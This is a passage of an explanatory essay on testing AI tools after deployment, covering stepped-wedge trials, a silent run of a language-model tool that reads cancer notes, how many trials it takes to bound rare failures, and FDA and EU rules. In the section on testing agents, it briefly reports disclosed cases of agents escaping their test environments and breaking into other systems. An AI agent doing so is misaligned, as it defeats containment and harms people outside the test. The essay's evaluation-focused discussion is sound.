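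A hospital that plans to introduce a tool ward by ward can turn the rollout into a trial, called a stepped-wedge trial, at little extra cost by choosing the order of the wards at random. With eight wards and two starting each month, every ward has the tool by the fourth month. Researchers compare wards with and without the tool in the same month, so they don't credit it with an improvement that came from something else, such as the end of the flu season. They can make this comparison only until the last wards start using the tool.

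#### After the tool is in use

A hospital can keep measuring a tool's accuracy by hiding its output for randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues, who describe this as a perpetual or recurring randomized trial, object that once clinicians have built a tool into their work, patients without it may be at risk or get less than their share of care. This objection is strong if a trial has shown that the tool helps, but much weaker for the many tools without such evidence, since nobody knows whether patients lose anything by going without a score. The choice is easier for AI companies, because everyone still gets a model when users are randomly assigned to an old or a new one.

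Monitoring patient outcomes instead avoids the ethical problem, but outcomes can stay the same even when the tool is accurate, or improve because of the season. One proposed statistical alarm keeps a running total of the evidence that a model's calibration has changed. But in simulations it worked less well as clinicians trusted the model more, which is when treatment most distorts the recorded outcomes.

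Incident counts can mislead even when they come with a measure of use. In an example from Lin and colleagues, companies testing self-driving cars in California reported their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged, but each chose its own routes and vehicles, so a lower disengagement rate did not imply a safer car. A stronger study compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Such studies depend on records held by an operator with an interest in the result, as OpenAI had when it checked its own forecasts.

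### A silent test of a tool that reads cancer notes

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one tool on old records, then in a silent deployment, and then in a randomized study. Drugs called immune checkpoint inhibitors help the immune system attack tumours, but in up to 40% of patients the immune system also damages healthy organs. Clinicians often describe this damage only in free-text notes, so someone has to read the notes to count the cases.

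The tool uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini to look for six of these side effects, such as inflammation of the lungs or the heart muscle. For each one, it decides whether the note describes a current or a past problem, how severe the problem was, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was. The researchers developed the tool's instructions on 26 notes, all from patients with lung inflammation, and tested it on 263 others. From May to July 2025, they ran it silently on 884 new notes.

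They measured accuracy with F1, a score that is high only if PPV and sensitivity are both high:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 for detecting current side effects fell from 0.92 on the old notes to 0.72 in the silent run. For past side effects, F1 in the silent run was 0.79.

The live figures combine three yes-or-no judgements: whether the side effect is present, whether the clinician blamed the drug and whether the clinician expressed any certainty. The 0.92 covers only the first, but the old-note scores for the other two were 0.92 and 0.93, so combining them explains little of the drop. To make the comparison fairer, the table averages the old-note scores over all three judgements, for current and past problems.

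| Inflammation of the | Old notes | Live notes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Skin | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Bowel | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Liver | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Thyroid | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Heart muscle | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The scoring method may also differ, which is harder to adjust for. The old-note detection score averages the F1 for finding a side effect with the F1 for recognizing its absence, and the second is usually higher when most notes mention no side effect. The researchers do not mention this averaging for the live results. If they left it out, the true drop is smaller than it appears in the table.

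The score for lung inflammation fell furthest, although this was the only condition the researchers had used to develop the instructions. They may have fitted the instructions too closely to 26 old notes. But this is one condition out of six, and the scores have no confidence intervals, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Gallifant and colleagues think the drop probably came from a wider range of patients, new note templates and differences in how clinicians write, but a silent run can't separate these causes. The researchers could find out how much of the drop came from the choice of notes by applying the live selection rule to notes from an earlier year and labeling the ones it selects. They say they anticipated lower performance but give no forecast, so nobody can check whether they expected a drop this large.

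#### What the silent run cost and what it left out

Running the tool on all 884 notes cost about $18.50. Labelling by hand is far more expensive, because research staff in the same project took a median of seven minutes per note, and at that pace 884 notes would take about 105 hours. An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes, and the assistant labelled the rest alone. The study was not blinded, so if the assistant saw the tool's answers before labelling, even the live scores may be too high.

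In the randomized part, 17 research staff labelled some notes with the tool and others without it. The tool cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four, and the share of notes with all six current severity grades correct rose from 19% to 26%. But these notes came from the old set, on which the tool had scored much better than it did live, so the results probably overstate how much it would help with current notes. Drawing the notes from the silent run would have avoided this. Staff also agreed with one another far more when they used the tool, perhaps partly because they accepted the same suggestions, right or wrong.

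*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent study cannot directly show that a tool saves staff time. But silent studies are fairly easy to approve. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that they typically qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States, though the reviewers must still decide whether the tool counts as a medical device. Researchers should agree beforehand on what to do if the hidden output reveals a danger that the patient's doctors have missed.

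Silent studies have no formal guidance yet, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Adelaide University reports that the international CANAIRI project is writing some.

### Why agents are harder to test silently

Gallifant and colleagues call their system agentic because several instances of the model divide the work. The system only reads notes and returns labels, so a silent run changes nothing in the hospital. But an agent that edits files, sends messages or places orders changes its surroundings, and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

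Suppose a hospital wants to silently test an agent that cancels duplicate drug orders. If the software lets the agent cancel an order, the test is no longer silent. If the software blocks it, the agent gets an error message and spends the rest of the run dealing with a problem it would not have in use. The hospital could give the agent a copy of the record, but a pharmacist may cancel the duplicate in the real record ten minutes later, and the copy would then be out of date. Another model could simulate the responses, as in OpenAI's replays of coding sessions, but the test would then be only as good as the simulation.

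The test environment also has to confine the agent, because an agent that gets out can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which agents left their test environments and broke into other systems.

A safer test is to stop at many real decision points, record what the agent would do next and compare that with what a person did. This works for single steps but can miss errors that build up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

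The developer can then release the agent in stages, expanding its permissions instead of its number of users. At first it only proposes actions for a person to approve, then it takes actions that are easy to undo, and later it takes the rest. The first stage is useful only while the person checks the proposals, and someone who has approved 500 good ones may not read the next one carefully.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

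If a system has no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A developer who wants to show that a harmful failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses therefore needs about 300,000 trials with no failures.

(If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) The 884 notes in the silent run could at best have ruled out a fault that occurs in one note in 300.

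Safe systems can easily fail this test.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 3,000,000 | 90% |

A system that fails a third as often as the developer allows would still produce at least one failure 63% of the time. With exactly one failure, the developer needs about 474,000 trials to establish the same bound. Comparing two systems takes many more trials, about 4.7 million of each for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as an old one that fails once in 100,000 uses.

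The trials also have to be independent. A developer could reach 300,000 by running 1,000 prompts 300 times each, but if the failure depends mostly on the prompt, this is closer to 1,000 trials, and the bound is about 3 in 1,000.

More trials do not repair an unrepresentative sample either. Suppose a share *w* of real use is of a kind that the test never includes, such as agents working inside companies. The test gives no information about that share, so in the worst case every such use fails, and the bound for all uses is

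(1 − *w*) × 3/*n* + *w*

If *w* is 10%, the bound stays above 10% however large *n* becomes. The system is unlikely to fail in every untested use, but even a modest problem there is enough to make the test misleading. If the system fails once in 1,000 of the untested uses and never elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. Thirty million trials on the other 90% would not reveal this, but a few thousand on the untested 10% probably would.

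Developers can find failures sooner by oversampling risky requests, provided they know how common each kind of request is in real use and weight the results to match.

### What standards and laws require

Medical journals use reporting standards, which are checklists of what a paper should describe. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. Its checklist includes how the test data differ from the development data, which helps readers interpret a performance gap. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small live tests of a tool, and *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* notes that it includes safety and human factors. Neither standard requires anyone to run a live study.

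*TRIAGE* recommends two further standards for randomized trials: SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the results. Trials come closest to fixing a prediction in advance, because the plan normally states the effect size the researchers expect, which they use to calculate how many patients they need. Readers can compare that figure with the result, though papers seldom emphasize the comparison.

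In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule requiring them to measure whether an AI device stays accurate. Its January 2025 draft guidance would go further, advising that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". However, according to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the draft says only that companies may include such a plan in their applications. The guidance is non-binding and was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed it among the guidance to finalize over the following year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize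 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

A manufacturer can also describe future updates to a device in a predetermined change control plan, then make them without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the plan includes performance requirements for the changes, so the manufacturer has to check each update against a standard set beforehand. That standard is a minimum, not a forecast of how the update will perform on live patients.

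In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists ideas from the agency's discussion paper, including silent deployment before approval, and regular benchmark tests and clinician review of samples after approval. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice and may need new legal powers for the monitoring. Without those powers, the trade would be risky because patients would take on the extra uncertainty while monitoring remained optional.

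The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested their models. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, mainly the most capable ones, developers must also run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds monitoring after release.

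| Rule | Legal force | Does it require checking a forecast against live results? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI and DECIDE-AI | None; journals may require them | No |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | None; journals may require them | No, but trial plans usually state an expected effect |
| FDA draft on AI devices | None; draft guidance | No |
| FDA change control plans | Optional, but the manufacturer must follow the plan to skip a new application | Only against a minimum standard for updates |
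| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | No |

A developer could therefore comply with the Act by documenting a test that predicted almost no failures and later reporting serious incidents, without comparing the incidents with the prediction.
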